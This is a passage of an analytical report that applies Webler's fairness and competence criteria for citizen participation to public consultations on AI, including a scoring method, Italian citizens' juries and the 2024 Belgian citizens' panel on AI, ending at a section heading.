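# Judging public participation in AI by Renn, Webler and Wiedemann's criteria of fairness and competence

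## What the fairness and competence criteria require

Public participation gives people outside government a part in a public decision, through formats such as hearings, advisory committees and citizen panels. Fairness and competence are two criteria for judging how well it works. An exercise is fair if everyone potentially affected has an equal chance to attend, raise matters, discuss and take part in deciding. It is competent if participants get the information they need and disputed claims are settled using the best available procedures. *Fairness and Competence in Citizen Participation*, edited by Renn, Webler and Wiedemann (1995), applied these criteria to environmental decisions on matters such as waste sites and energy policy. Governments and companies now consult the public about AI in some of the same formats, and whoever pays for such an exercise faces the same problem of how to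 judge whether it was good.

### The workshop and the book

By the early 1990s, governments in North America and Europe were trying many ways to involve citizens in environmental decisions. When decisions had been left to experts, the public had often refused to accept the results, and experts who reasoned from general theories had missed things that people living near a site knew. But there was no agreed way to tell a good participation exercise from a bad one.

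*"Right" Discourse in Citizen Participation* (Webler, 1995), the chapter that sets out the criteria, opens with a public meeting about a landfill. After almost three and a half hours of heated discussion with citizens, a state environmental official called the project "a complete failure" because it had ended any chance of siting a landfill in that part of the state. The official blamed NIMBY ("not in my backyard"), the habit of opposing any unwelcome facility near one's own home. A resident who had come to stop the landfill could have called the same meeting a triumph. Both judgments would depend only on what happened to the landfill and would leave out how the meeting was run, including who had heard about it, who got to speak, and whether anyone could answer a technical question.

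In late July 1992 twenty-two analysts and practitioners of participation from the United States and Europe spent three days on the problem in Morschach, a small resort in the Swiss Alps. They wanted to know how environmental policy could protect nature effectively and also represent public values adequately. Renn, Webler and Wiedemann had drafted a framework for evaluation before the meeting, and the book applies it to eight models of participation:

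- citizens' advisory committees
- planning cells, a German type of panel whose members are chosen by lot
- citizens' juries, a similar American format
- a citizens' initiative concerned with a German stream, the Varresbecker Bach
- regulatory negotiation, in which an agency and the interested parties draft a rule together
- mediation
- voluntary siting of noxious facilities in return for compensation
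- the Dutch national debate on energy policy

Each model has two chapters, one presenting it and one criticising it. Renn, Webler and Schweizer (2025), in *Introduction*, kept this pairing for a revised edition. Webler's chapter was meant to supply a common standard, without which the sixteen chapters would have been separate personal opinions.

### What a speaker vouches for

Webler based the fairness and competence criteria on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. His work applies to participation because Renn and colleagues treat participation as communication. If a public meeting is essentially people talking to one another about what to do, then a theory of what makes talk legitimate also explains what makes the meeting legitimate.

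Habermas distinguishes two ways of dealing with other people. In strategic action, Hammond (2025) explains in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation*, people mainly want to get their way. In communicative action, they try to reach an understanding about whether their claims are valid, and anyone may later reopen whatever they agree on. A company that invites the neighbours in to wear down their opposition is acting strategically. If its managers would drop the plan on hearing a good enough objection, they are acting communicatively. An observer may not be able to tell the difference from a transcript.

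People try to reach an understanding about validity claims, which are what a speaker implicitly vouches for in saying something. The four validity claims are that the statement is comprehensible, that it is true, that it is normatively right, and that the speaker is sincere. Suppose a manager from a city's welfare office addresses a citizens' panel, a group chosen largely by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and writes joint recommendations. The manager says, "The AI system should decide benefit claims, because it is less biased than our caseworkers."

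A manager who tells the panel that the system should decide claims because it is less biased than the caseworkers is vouching for four things. The first is that the panel can understand the words, although "biased" has several meanings and "decide" could mean anything from making a final ruling to showing a suggestion on a caseworker's screen. The second is that the system is less biased than the caseworkers. The third is that it is right for a machine to settle such claims if it is less biased. The fourth is that the manager believes all this and has not come to defend a staff cut that the city has already budgeted for.

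A panel member can challenge any of the four claims, and each challenge needs its own answer. The manager can't use error statistics to answer the objection that a person in need is owed a decision by a human being, or establish the error rate by showing good faith. Much of the bad temper at public meetings probably comes from this sort of mismatch, where one side asks whether something is right and the other replies that it is safe.

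The ideal speech situation is Habermas's model of a discussion in which such challenges get a proper hearing. People in it agree only because of the better argument, not because of any form of power. Under the rules Hammond gives, everyone able to speak and act may take part, and everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from outside or from within the speaker, may keep anyone from using these rights.

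### Fairness

The rules of the ideal speech situation concern opportunity, and Webler's criterion of fairness turns them into four opportunities that an observer can look for in a real meeting: to attend, to initiate (put something forward), to discuss and to decide. Each opportunity has to exist in three activities: setting the agenda and the rules, chairing the meeting and enforcing the rules, and the discussion itself. The first two matter because people can exercise power through them before any argument is heard. Four opportunities in three activities give a grid of twelve cells. *Die Qualität partizipativer und kooperativer Projekte in der Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Oppermann and Langer, 2002), a German report on the quality of participation projects, sets out the full grid. An English paraphrase follows.

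| Activity | Attend | Initiate | Discuss | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda and rules | Help define the problem, individually and as a group; have a say in the introduction of rules | Equal right to make proposals | Equal chance to discuss proposals and changes, with enough time | Equal influence on the decision, through procedures that aim at consensus |
| Moderation and enforcement of rules | Agree to the enforcement of the rules; be able to check on the moderator | Equal chance to propose or comment on a moderator and a style of moderation | Equal chance, and time, to discuss the proposed moderator and the manner of moderating | Equal influence on the choice of moderator and style, through procedures that aim at consensus |
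| Discussion | Every potentially affected person can attend, help define terms and contribute knowledge, anecdotes included; all kinds of knowledge count equally; participants can expose strategic behaviour and errors of judgement | Equal chance to raise or challenge validity claims of all four kinds | Equal chance to raise or challenge validity claims of all four kinds | A method for settling disputes over each kind of claim, chosen by consensus before the discussion begins |

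Only the bottom row of the three concerns the discussion itself. Organisers who call a process fair usually mean this row: everybody got a turn, and nobody shouted anybody down. A panel on the welfare office's AI system could do this perfectly and still do badly on the grid, because the city had fixed the question ("How should we introduce the system?") and hired the moderator before the first citizen arrived. Habermas made a related complaint that assemblies convened for a sitting deal with problems more than they discover them. Hammond takes this to mean that they follow the interests of the sponsor, the body that commissions an exercise and receives its results.

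The requirement in the top left cell is one of the hardest for a sponsor to meet. If participants are allowed to define the problem, the welfare panel might decide that the problem is too few caseworkers and that the AI system is a distraction.

Attendance is hard to judge when an exercise picks people by lot. A lottery among 100,000 residents for 40 seats is fair in that each resident has the same chance of a seat, but it leaves out 99,960 of them, including nearly all of those whose benefits the system would decide. The bottom left cell, which requires an opportunity for every potentially affected person, fits an open meeting better. However, an open meeting draws people with free evenings and strong views. Anyone applying the grid has to decide which sense of "equal chance" is meant and should state that choice.

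The "decide" column is also narrower than it looks. It covers decisions inside the forum: which rules, which moderator, which way of settling a dispute. It puts no duty on the sponsor. Oppermann and Langer point out that Webler's model covers neither how a process gets started nor how its results enter the formal decision afterwards. Uptake, meaning what the sponsor does with the results and whether it gives reasons, therefore lies outside the 1995 criteria. An exercise could fill all twelve cells and end in a drawer. (The later criteria that Webler (2025), in *Legitimacy in Practice*, proposes do take in outcomes.)

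### Competence

A group whose members have equal chances to speak can still reach a wrong conclusion. Forty people with equal speaking time but no error figures could agree that the AI system is less biased when it is not. In the ideal speech situation the better argument wins, but participants need evidence and some way of testing it to tell which argument is better. Competence therefore requires access to knowledge and its interpretations, and the best available procedures for selecting among what people claim to know. Access to interpretations matters because a table of error rates is of little use to a panel if the only person who can explain it works for the vendor.

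*Public Participation in Watershed Management Planning* (Webler and Tuler, 2001) explains that Habermas defined competence by the capabilities of individuals, whereas Webler defined it by the procedure, as the use of the best available techniques for resolving disputes over validity claims. If competence belonged to individuals, an organiser could improve a panel's score by inviting better-educated people, and a sponsor could dismiss an unwelcome recommendation because the citizens did not understand the technology. On Webler's definition, their lack of understanding is a defect in the process, and the organiser is responsible for it. An evaluator therefore judges competence by reading the briefing papers and the list of experts, not by testing the citizens' knowledge.

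Oppermann and Langer make this point less clear when they write that competence refers both to the quality of the arguments and to the communicative competence of the participants. Webler and Tuler are the better authority, since one of them devised the criterion. But the confusion is understandable, because several items in the German list, such as chances for participants to learn how to compromise and resolve conflicts, concern skills. These items fit Webler's definition well enough if they are read as things the process must supply.

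The right procedure depends on the kind of claim in dispute. Webler follows Habermas in assigning a type of discourse to each of the four validity claims. Every type requires participants to clear up misunderstandings before they agree on anything, and to test claims by methods that everyone accepts as proven.

In explicative discourse, participants settle what they mean by their terms. They need access to recognised standards and definitions, and enough spare time in the schedule to sort out problems of understanding. The procedure has to make definitions explicit and check that everybody is using the same ones. On the welfare panel, for example, the manager may call the system "unbiased" because it wrongly refuses people from different ethnic groups equally often, while a panel member may take the word to mean that the groups get benefits at equal rates. A system can satisfy one definition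 and fail the other, so the panel could spend a day arguing about whether the system is biased without having agreed on what that means. Oppermann and Langer warn that a quarrel over a definition may conceal a disagreement about norms. This warning applies to the panel, because no standards body can decide which kind of equality a city owes its residents.

Theoretical discourse settles what is true, and most of its requirements concern experts. Participants must agree on which experts to bring in, or get money to hire their own, and have time to consult them. Independent experts or representatives of the groups involved must review the reports. Participants must also hear the range of expert opinion and how uncertain the facts are. The procedure must separate the factual and normative parts of a statement and let participants turn to an outside expert panel. Participants must be able to decide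 by consensus how far to rely on experts at all. Lawyers must check that the results are legal.

Anecdotal and intuitive knowledge also has a place in theoretical discourse, and the organisers should help to improve it, for instance by arranging site visits or inviting people in a similar position elsewhere to speak. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists and sheep farmers in the English county of Cumbria clashed over how to measure and handle contaminated soil, and the farmers' knowledge of the land was relevant to both. At the welfare office, a caseworker would have similar knowledge of which boxes on the form applicants regularly misread. If the AI system learned from those forms, that knowledge is directly relevant to its error rate, and the vendor's documentation will not include it.

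In practical discourse, participants settle what is right. Of the four discourses, it depends most on broad participation by the people affected, because no expert can speak for them on what they should have to put up with. The organisers therefore have to work out who is affected. Oppermann and Langer describe two ways to do this, objective criteria and people's own sense of being affected, and Webler's scheme calls for both. Considering people's own sense of being affected lets in some whom a legal definition would exclude. Objective criteria work fairly well for a benefits system, since the city has a list of claimants, but they would be of little use for a general-purpose chatbot.

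Practical discourse also requires removing physical, social, economic and symbolic barriers to taking part, working in small groups, and bringing out everyone's values and interests. The procedure should discourage participants from disregarding others' moral views out of prejudice. Perhaps the most useful requirement is a mutual check, in which people who hold a value examine it together with those who would live with its consequences. For example, a panel member who values efficiency would have to defend it to a claimant whose application the system had refused.

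Participants use therapeutic discourse, which involves no therapy despite its name, to settle whether people mean what they say. Listeners cannot observe sincerity directly, so they rely on empathy, reputation and the speaker's past conduct, and they learn some of it only afterwards. The requirements are therefore indirect. Participants discuss each other's commitments, promises and past conduct, as well as the organisational limits on the project. For example, if the city has already signed the contract for the AI system, the panel should hear about it on the first morning.

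This heading also covers feelings. Webler's scheme provides for a method, acceptable to everyone, of translating an expression of feeling into its factual and normative parts and then checking the result with the person who expressed it. Suppose a claimant says, "That thing frightens me." The moderator might suggest that she expects a false fraud alert to be impossible to reverse, which is a factual matter the panel can investigate, and that she thinks a human being should have to sign every refusal, which is a normative one. The moderator then asks her if that is what she meant, because the translation may be wrong, and a careless one could remove her fear from the record.

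Fairness and competence overlap at one point, equal access to knowledge. It appears under competence but is plainly a matter of fairness too, and Oppermann and Langer mention it under both. If only the vendor can see the test data, an evaluator will find the same fault under both criteria.

### An ideal that no meeting reaches

The obvious objection is that no real meeting can be an ideal speech situation. Meetings have to end, and people come with unequal confidence, education and free time. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, as Hammond presents her view, goes further. She argues that words have settled meanings only because somebody's usage has prevailed over the alternatives, so discussion without power is impossible even in principle. She thinks that aiming for such discussion does harm, because it hides the power at work and makes it look natural.

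A defender of Webler can reply that the ideal is a yardstick, which is useful even if nobody reaches it. In Oppermann and Langer's account, Webler's premise is that one can only judge how well a method of participation works by comparing it with an ideal. Suppose two panels on the welfare office's AI system are alike except that the members of one can call their own experts. Neither panel is free of power, but we can use the ideal to explain why that one is better and what the organisers of the other should change. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it answers the complaint about the hall closing at ten. It also partly answers Mouffe, since a grid with a row for who controls the moderator is a fairly good way to find hidden power.

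The ideal leaves much unsolved, including how to measure a real project against it. Oppermann and Langer note that Webler recommends no method for doing this. The two panels in the example were easy to compare because they differed in only one respect. Suppose instead that one panel set its own agenda and heard a single expert, while the other heard ten experts on a question chosen by the city. Both would fall short of the ideal, but there would be no way to tell from it which panel was better.

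The criteria can measure how far a process is from the ideal, but they don't show how to reach it, because a step towards the ideal is not always an improvement when other conditions stay the same. For example, if everyone has an equal right to rewrite the agenda in a room with two practised lobbyists and thirty-eight people who have never chaired anything, the lobbyists may end up writing it. A fixed agenda might have protected the others. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, observed that theories of deliberation had so far offered little guidance to people acting in existing democracies, with their material and political inequality.

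Habermas did not want the ideal speech situation used as a yardstick. Hammond argues that, for Habermas, people must presuppose it when they argue in earnest, since there would be little point in offering reasons if they thought reasons could never count. It is not a blueprint for a meeting, and presupposing it does not involve "any kind of correspondence or comparison between idea and reality". Using it as a yardstick requires such a comparison, so Habermas's theory gives the criteria little authority. They have to be justified on simpler grounds. Fairness matters because people cannot object if they are shut out, and competence matters because they need the figures in order to check them. These are good reasons and do not depend on the theory of communicative action, but they do not show that these two criteria are the only ones that matter or that everyone must accept them.

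Webler came to doubt that everyone holds the same criteria for a good participation process. An earlier study of forest planning had led him and Tuler to conclude that one should not expect criteria to be universally held, and they cite Webler's own 1995 chapter as a theory that assumes they are. Webler and Tuler then asked 21 watershed planners and activists in Massachusetts to sort statements about the design of a participation process by importance, from −5 to +5, and found four distinct perspectives. The statement that a compelling case should change the outcome, which is close to the central idea of the ideal speech situation, scored +5 in one perspective and −4 in another. Equal status for all, however affected they believe they are, ranged from +2 to −4. With 21 people at a single workshop, the study can show that such disagreement exists even among experienced people who care about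 participation, but not how common it is.

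## How to score a participation exercise

Webler's criteria come without a method of measurement, so an evaluator has to build one. The evaluator decides what to judge, turns each criterion into questions, names the evidence that would answer them, rates each criterion separately, and reports the ratings side by side instead of averaging them. Most of this has to happen before the exercise begins, because the discussion has to be recorded as it takes place.

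### From criteria to ratings

An evaluator can judge a design, which is a format as a handbook describes it, or an event, which is what happened on a particular occasion. Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer's *Public Participation Methods* (2000) judges designs. Oppermann and Langer describe it as rating standard formats, such as the referendum, the public hearing and the focus group, without any particular application in mind. Such ratings help someone choose a format, but a city can't use them to judge whether its own panel on the welfare office's AI system went well, because a good format can still have a poor moderator.

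The evaluator also has to decide when the exercise starts and ends. An evaluation that covers only the days the panel met will miss how the city chose the question and what it did with the answer.

The scorer then turns each criterion into one or more questions that a document or a person could answer. For example, the scorer asks whether participants could reject the moderator and whether anybody told them they could, because asking whether the moderation was fair only yields an opinion. The table below lists the questions for the welfare panel, with the evidence to collect and a sign of trouble for each. It merges some of Webler's cells.

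| Question | Evidence | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Did everyone affected have an equal chance to attend? | Invitation records, refusals, drop-outs, census data | Benefit claimants refuse far more often than other residents |
| Could participants change the question, the agenda or the rules? | Successive drafts of the agenda, minutes | Members proposed changes and the organisers made none |
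| Could participants choose or check on the moderator? | The moderator's contract, recordings, interviews | The moderator answers only to the city |
| Did participants have an equal chance to raise and challenge claims? | Transcripts, observers' notes, a confidential survey | Members gave up trying to speak |
| Did participants get the information they needed? | Briefing pack, list of experts, log of requests | The vendor never supplied the error rates |
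| Did the process settle disputed claims by the best available procedures? | Transcripts, expert reviews, draft recommendations | A disputed figure reaches the final report unchecked |

Scoring an exercise requires more than one kind of evidence. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* recommends a confidential survey of members as the minimum, and advises evaluators to balance members' perceptions with documents and other objective evidence. It considers observation essential for judging whether people had equal opportunities to speak, but warns against putting too many observers in a small group. Oppermann and Langer report that the American negotiation scholars Lawrence Susskind and Jeffrey Cruikshank thought the best test of fairness was to ask the parties most affected. Doing this properly is expensive. Refusals and drop-outs are informative and cheap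 to count, so an evaluator can use a group's decision to stay away or walk out as a rough substitute.

The evidence probably won't support a finer scale than "met", "partly met", "not met" and "unknown". The evaluator should write down beforehand what would earn each rating, and a second person should rate the same material independently. The scale needs "unknown" because missing evidence shouldn't count as either a pass or a failure. For example, a city may have kept no record of who declined an invitation, which doesn't show that the selection was fair or unfair.

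The last step is to report the rating for each item rather than an average. Suppose "met" scores 2, "partly met" 1 and "not met" 0. A panel that controlled its agenda but heard no independent expert would average 1 on those two items, and so would a panel that partly met both. The average would hide the first panel's need for independent experts. It would also give agenda control and expertise equal weight without a reason.

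*Who's framing who?* (2001), a short comparison of exercises mostly on science and technology, judges each criterion separately, naming a best and a weaker performer on each. Danish scenario exercises did best on framing and scope, and the Swiss PubliForum on the timeframe considered. No exercise earned the top place for transparency, a common failing that a table of averages would have hidden.

### An invented example: one person speaks for 16 minutes

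In this invented example, eight members of the welfare panel discuss the AI system for 40 minutes. The recording shows that one of them, a retired accountant, speaks for 16 minutes, or 40% of the time. An equal share would be 5 minutes, or 12.5%. The other seven share the remaining 24 minutes, an average of just under three and a half minutes each.

The timings suggest that the discussion was unfair, but they don't yet prove it. Fairness requires an equal chance to speak, and people with equal chances may still speak for different lengths of time. The accountant may have talked over everybody, but the timings would be the same if the accountant had once audited the benefits office and the other members spent the session asking about it.

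To tell these apart, the evaluator notes from the recording how each of the accountant's turns began, how often other members tried to speak and failed, and whether the moderator invited the quiet members to speak. Every member then answers the question "Was there something you wanted to say and could not?" in a confidential survey.

If the moderator offered the floor to all seven and all seven answer no, the panel meets the criterion on this point, despite the 40%. If two members tried repeatedly to speak, the accountant cut them off each time, and both answer yes, the panel fails it. A member who never tried to speak but answers yes is harder to score. Nobody stopped her, but Webler's scheme requires organisers to remove social and symbolic barriers, and feeling out of place among confident talkers is one. The panel seems to merit "partly met" at most in this case.

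Other sessions help as well. If the accountant takes 40% of the time whatever the subject, expertise becomes a less plausible explanation.

Equal speaking times wouldn't prove fairness either. A moderator could give all eight members five minutes each and still rule every question about the vendor's contract out of order.

### Waste strategies in England and juries in Italy

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deliberative Processes*, Petts (2001) used criteria based on fairness and competence to judge four cases in which English local authorities developed waste strategies. The authorities had used community advisory committees and citizens' juries, and Petts drew lessons from these cases for an optimum process. Because all four concerned the same kind of decision in the same country, differences between them are easier to trace to the process.

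Mannarini and Fedi (2018), in *Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation*, studied three Italian citizens' juries with randomly selected members. Two met in Turin for two days each, with 22 and 42 members, to discuss devolution, the transfer of powers from the state to the regions. The third had 50 members and met for six days in Castelfranco, a small town in Tuscany, to discuss a planned biomass gasification plant. The researchers gave jurors questionnaires before and after the juries, interviewed 27 of them, and coded 2,133 speaking turns from 20 videotaped sessions.

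| Property | Indicators | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Number and length of turns; jurors' ratings of whether others dominated | Moderators took 32.9% of turns; jurors averaged 5.9 turns a session, but some took only one |
| Cooperation | Share of turns relevant to the issue; interviews about the atmosphere | 73.6% of turns were relevant on average, from about half in some sessions to nearly all in others |
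| Openness to other views | Turns seeking information; turns offering a new argument or perspective; ratings of pressure to conform | Almost no turns offered anything new; most requests for information came when jurors were preparing questions for experts |

Jurors contributed unequally and noticed it, yet in interviews they described the process as open and democratic. Mannarini and Fedi conclude that jurors perceived the process as fair, which is weaker than finding that it was fair. The interviewees were jurors who had agreed to further contact, and the questionnaire statistics imply that the comparison between juries used answers from only 71 of the 114 jurors. People who felt shut out may have been less willing to take part in the interviews or the questionnaire. Jurors also tended to attribute dominance to personality and overlook the situation, and a juror who blames her own shyness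 won't report that the moderator never called on her.

The Castelfranco jury shows why an evaluator needs several indicators. Its members rated dominance by others at 10.9 on a scale from 3 to 15, significantly higher than the 8.4 and 9.3 in Turin. Before the discussions, fewer than half opposed the plant and 38% had no definite opinion, but by the end almost all were against it. Such a swing could come from good evidence or from group pressure. The researchers suggest that pressure to conform was stronger there than in Turin, but the difference in ratings of that pressure was not statistically significant. In the interviews, jurors said the experts' explanations were the turning point, which suggests that the swing came more from evidence.

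Members of all three juries learned mainly from the experts and hardly at all from one another. Mannarini and Fedi think the timetable may be the cause, since jurors had 60 to 90 minutes for set tasks such as drafting questions. They recommend alternating tightly and loosely structured sessions. The lack of new ideas is not in itself a failure of competence as Webler defines it, because the jurors got information and could question the people who supplied it. But it makes the choice of experts much more important, because a one-sided list will probably produce a one-sided recommendation if jurors rarely add anything the experts left out.

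These indicators cover the discussion but not who set the agenda or chose the moderators. At Castelfranco, the local authorities convened the jury only after they had taken a set of decisions. This may have been the exercise's worst fault, but the researchers knew about it from the context, and the indicators couldn't have revealed it.

### What the 1995 criteria leave out

An evaluator who used only the 1995 criteria could miss that fault too. Later lists of criteria also cover how a process starts and what happens to its results.

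Rowe and Frewer proposed nine criteria in two groups. Five concern whether the wider public can accept the process: representativeness, independence, early involvement, influence and transparency. Independence means that the people running the exercise are not biased towards the sponsor or anyone else, and influence means that the results have a genuine effect on policy. Early involvement would have caught the problem at Castelfranco. The other four criteria concern whether the process runs effectively: access to resources, a clear definition of the task, structured decision-making and cost-effectiveness.

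Independence needs a separate check because a sponsor can steer a result without breaking any rule of discussion. In the 1990s, a pharmaceutical company largely funded a Welsh citizens' jury on genetic testing. The organisers asked jurors what conditions should apply before the National Health Service offered tests for susceptibility to common diseases. A juror who thought the service should never offer these tests had no obvious place to say so. *Who's framing who?* lists the Welsh jury as the weaker performer on "diverse control".

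*Abfallwirtschaft 2005* (1999), a book by Renn and seven colleagues about citizens planning waste disposal in the northern Black Forest, adds legitimacy and efficiency to fairness and competence. The project had taught them that an assurance that participation will have an effect is central to its quality. In a summary by Langer and Oppermann, who was one of the seven colleagues, legitimacy requires a clear mandate from politicians, a link to the decision procedure required by law, and formal agreements before the process begins. Politicians must also commit in advance to responding to the recommendations, which remain advisory. The reasoning has to be documented well enough for outsiders to follow, and somebody has to present the results to the political bodies. Efficiency compares the time and money spent with the results, including benefits such as avoided court costs.

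The advance commitment is probably the most useful item here. A city can promise to answer the welfare panel point by point without having any say in what the panel recommends, so the commitment can support uptake without making the panel less independent.

For the 2025 edition, Webler revised the criteria and grouped them by input, process and outcome legitimacy, which correspond to an exercise's preparation, conduct and results. Procedural fairness and the validation of knowledge continue the original criteria of fairness and competence. He added clarity of purpose and the commitment of the agency that runs the process, so the criteria now place duties on the sponsor as well as the organisers. In the closing chapter, *Conclusions and Outlook*, Schweizer, Renn and Webler (2025) add that a representative group does not guarantee equity, because some members may still go unheard or have no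 power. Selection by lot can also miss the most marginalised people. The editors suggest adding formats such as focus groups aimed at those people, according to *Methods for Fair Citizen Participation* (2026), a press release from RIFS, the Potsdam institute where Renn and Schweizer work.

The OECD guidelines follow a similar sequence, from the integrity of the design to the experience of deliberating and the pathways to impact. Their eighteen criteria include unbiased framing, disclosure of funding, and declarations of interest by whoever prepares the evidence. They are easier to apply than Webler's 1995 grid because they come with questionnaires and a table matching criteria to methods. But they apply only to groups chosen by lot, and they require less participant control over the process. Organisers consult stakeholders and experts about the design, and members may suggest changes as they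 go along. Webler's grid gives participants an equal say over the agenda and the moderator from the start, so a sponsor who does well by the OECD's criteria could still score poorly on it.

The lists also differ on what a sponsor owes participants at the end. Rowe and Frewer's criterion requires an effect on policy. The OECD expects a public response, ideally one that accepts each recommendation or explains why not, followed by regular progress reports. But a sponsor can claim that the exercise influenced policy by accepting recommendations that match plans it already had, and it can meet a duty to respond while rejecting every recommendation. An evaluator should therefore record the sponsor's reasons and any change in its plans, using documents from before the exercise as the baseline. Even then, it may be hard to attribute a change in policy to the exercise, and the OECD acknowledges that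 evaluators still lack guidelines for assessing long-term impact.

### Questions for judging an exercise on AI

Eight questions cover the original criteria, with separate checks on sponsor independence and uptake. They leave out efficiency because a sponsor can make an exercise cheaper by making it worse, and it is easier to judge whether the money was well spent once the quality is known. Independence and uptake are scored separately because an exercise can do well on one and badly on the other. A company that runs its own exercise may find the results easier to use, but also easier to influence.

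1. **Attending:** Did everyone potentially affected have an equal chance to take part, and who was missing?
2. **Raising matters:** Could participants put forward topics of their own and change the question, the rules or the moderator?
3. **Discussing:** Did they have an equal chance to make and challenge claims?
4. **Deciding:** Did they have an equal influence on the group's conclusions?
5. **Information:** Did they get the facts and the range of expert opinion they needed, with help in interpreting them?
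6. **Disputed claims:** Did the process use the best available procedures to settle disagreements about meanings, facts, norms and sincerity?
7. **Sponsor independence:** Who paid, and did the sponsor control the question, the evidence, the moderation or the final report?
8. **Uptake:** What did the sponsor do with the results, and did it give reasons?

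## Three AI exercises judged by the criteria

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of an AI exercise against Webler's criteria. Researchers have judged such exercises by other standards. *Lost in Translation* (2025) uses a scale of participation levels from IAP2, an international association of participation practitioners, to describe how three countries engaged the public on AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework that covers, among other things, whether the public knows that a process exists. The ratings below are therefore this report's own, based on answering the eight questions from the organisers' documents.

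The three exercises are of different kinds. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI was a citizens' panel. Collective Constitutional AI was an alignment assembly, a process that collects public views to guide how an AI system or company should behave. Meta's 2023 Community Forum on generative AI was a deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the topic in small groups and question experts.

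An exercise is rated "met" if its documents describe the opportunity and nothing in them contradicts it, "partly met" if there is a clear gap, and "not met" if the organisers left the opportunity out. "No evidence" replaces "unknown". An equal chance to attend means an equal chance within the population that the organisers set out to represent. The documents show who wrote the agenda more reliably than they show what happened in the discussions, and a second rater could well place several entries one step higher or lower.

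| Question | Belgian panel | Collective Constitutional AI | Meta forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending | Partly met: lottery and practical help, but too few members with little schooling | Not met: organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI | Partly met: sample came from opt-in survey panels |
| Raising matters | Partly met: members chose the sub-themes but not the main questions | Partly met: participants could add statements, but only 275 of 1,127 survived moderation | Not met: fixed list of 38 proposals |
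| Discussing | Partly met: small groups, but one member felt unable to take part fully | Not met: votes only | Partly met: software managed the turns, but no speaking times |
| Deciding | Met: a vote on each message, with objections published | Partly met: everyone could vote, but researchers set the cut-off and the wording | Not met: no joint conclusion |
| Information | Partly met: demonstrations and experts, but little on how AI works | Not met: instructions and a page of common questions | Met: vetted briefing and competing experts |
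| Disputed claims | Partly met: experts reviewed the drafts, but a legal point stayed in doubt | Not met: no procedure except voting | Partly met: experts answered questions of fact, but value disputes stayed open |
| Sponsor independence | Partly met: the ministry set the frame, and members approved the text | Not met: the sponsors' researchers chose the examples, moderated and edited | Partly met: Meta chose the countries, and Stanford analysed the results |
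| Uptake | No evidence | Partly met: a trial model and one later principle | Partly met: a general account without the rejected findings |

### The Belgian citizens' panel

Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned a panel on AI as part of the programme for the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024. The firms Glassroots, Missions Publiques and VO Citizen organised it. The presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) contains the panel members' text and the organisers' account of the method.

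The organisers sent letters to 16,200 people chosen at random from a database of three million residents. Of these, 1,170 accepted, and a second selection, balanced by region, language, age, sex and social background, produced 60 members. Half the letters were meant for people in less favourable circumstances, who accept such invitations less often. Members received 320 euros each, childcare, a hotel room if they lived far away, and interpreting so that they could speak their own language. All 60 turned up and only three dropped out. Even so, just 10 of the 60 had no more than a lower secondary education, compared with a target of 22%, or about 13 people.

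The panel's sponsor set the questions but kept them broad. Over three weekends between February and April, the members considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European players should concentrate on for the next five years. The members began with their own thoughts about AI instead of a lecture, picked the sub-themes themselves, and heard speakers respond to what they had produced.

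The panel's form and timing limited it more than its questions did. The organisers suggested that members describe how AI might develop and leave out recommendations, because technical advice would soon be obsolete. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* presents this as an advantage, but a government can welcome a vision without acting on it. The presidency had also just finished negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so the panel met too late to affect the text. The Italian jury at Castelfranco had the same problem.

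The members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned experts on what AI is, and heard a presentation of the AI Act. The organisers deliberately kept explanations of how the technology works out of the discussions, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". Webler's definition of competence, however, makes the organisers responsible for supplying whatever understanding the members lack. The members seem to have agreed with Webler, since they recommended giving the public roughly the explanations the organisers had left out. They wrote that people need to know where the data comes from and how a system is trained in order to look at AI critically.

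The published list of speakers and experts consulted includes universities, government bodies and companies, with two people from Microsoft, but no trade union or digital rights group. A Microsoft employee also sat on the oversight committee. The absence of a trade union matters because the first of the panel's nine key messages is about work. On another message, about the economic system, a few members objected that they did not know enough to say anything conclusive.

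A late check can leave a disputed claim unresolved. The members were surprised to learn that the AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as low risk, and asked for a high-risk classification. A panel of experts commented on the drafts on the final weekend, but the point evidently remained open. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) describes a discussion at the launch of the members' report about whether the Act already adequately covers certain political uses of deepfakes. A press release on the Press Club website nevertheless presented deepfakes as a concern that EU policy does not sufficiently address.

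The panel did best on deciding. Members commented on the draft individually and together, then voted on whether to include each message in the report. Almost everyone approved all nine, and the organisers published the reasons of those who did not. One man agreed with the content but abstained because he felt he had had very little chance to join the debate. His complaint alone does not show that the discussion was unfair, but it might have gone unrecorded without the vote.

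The members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The fall is odd, since their own text warns of rising unemployment. The organisers treat the shift in attitudes as evidence that panels transform people. The 15 demonstrations of useful products could equally explain it, and there was no control group to help distinguish the two explanations.

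Belgian ministers, EU institutions, companies and civil society groups were due to respond at a ceremony on 25 May 2024. The panel's report came out for that event, so it can't include their replies or what they did afterwards. In their introduction, the members asked for follow-up, so an evaluator should first look for a point-by-point answer.

The 40 members of a newer assembly, held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is easier to check whether anyone has acted on concrete proposals like these than on a vision. But a university centre started the initiative, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, and a university can't legislate, so somebody else would have to take up most proposals for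 regulation.

### Collective Constitutional AI

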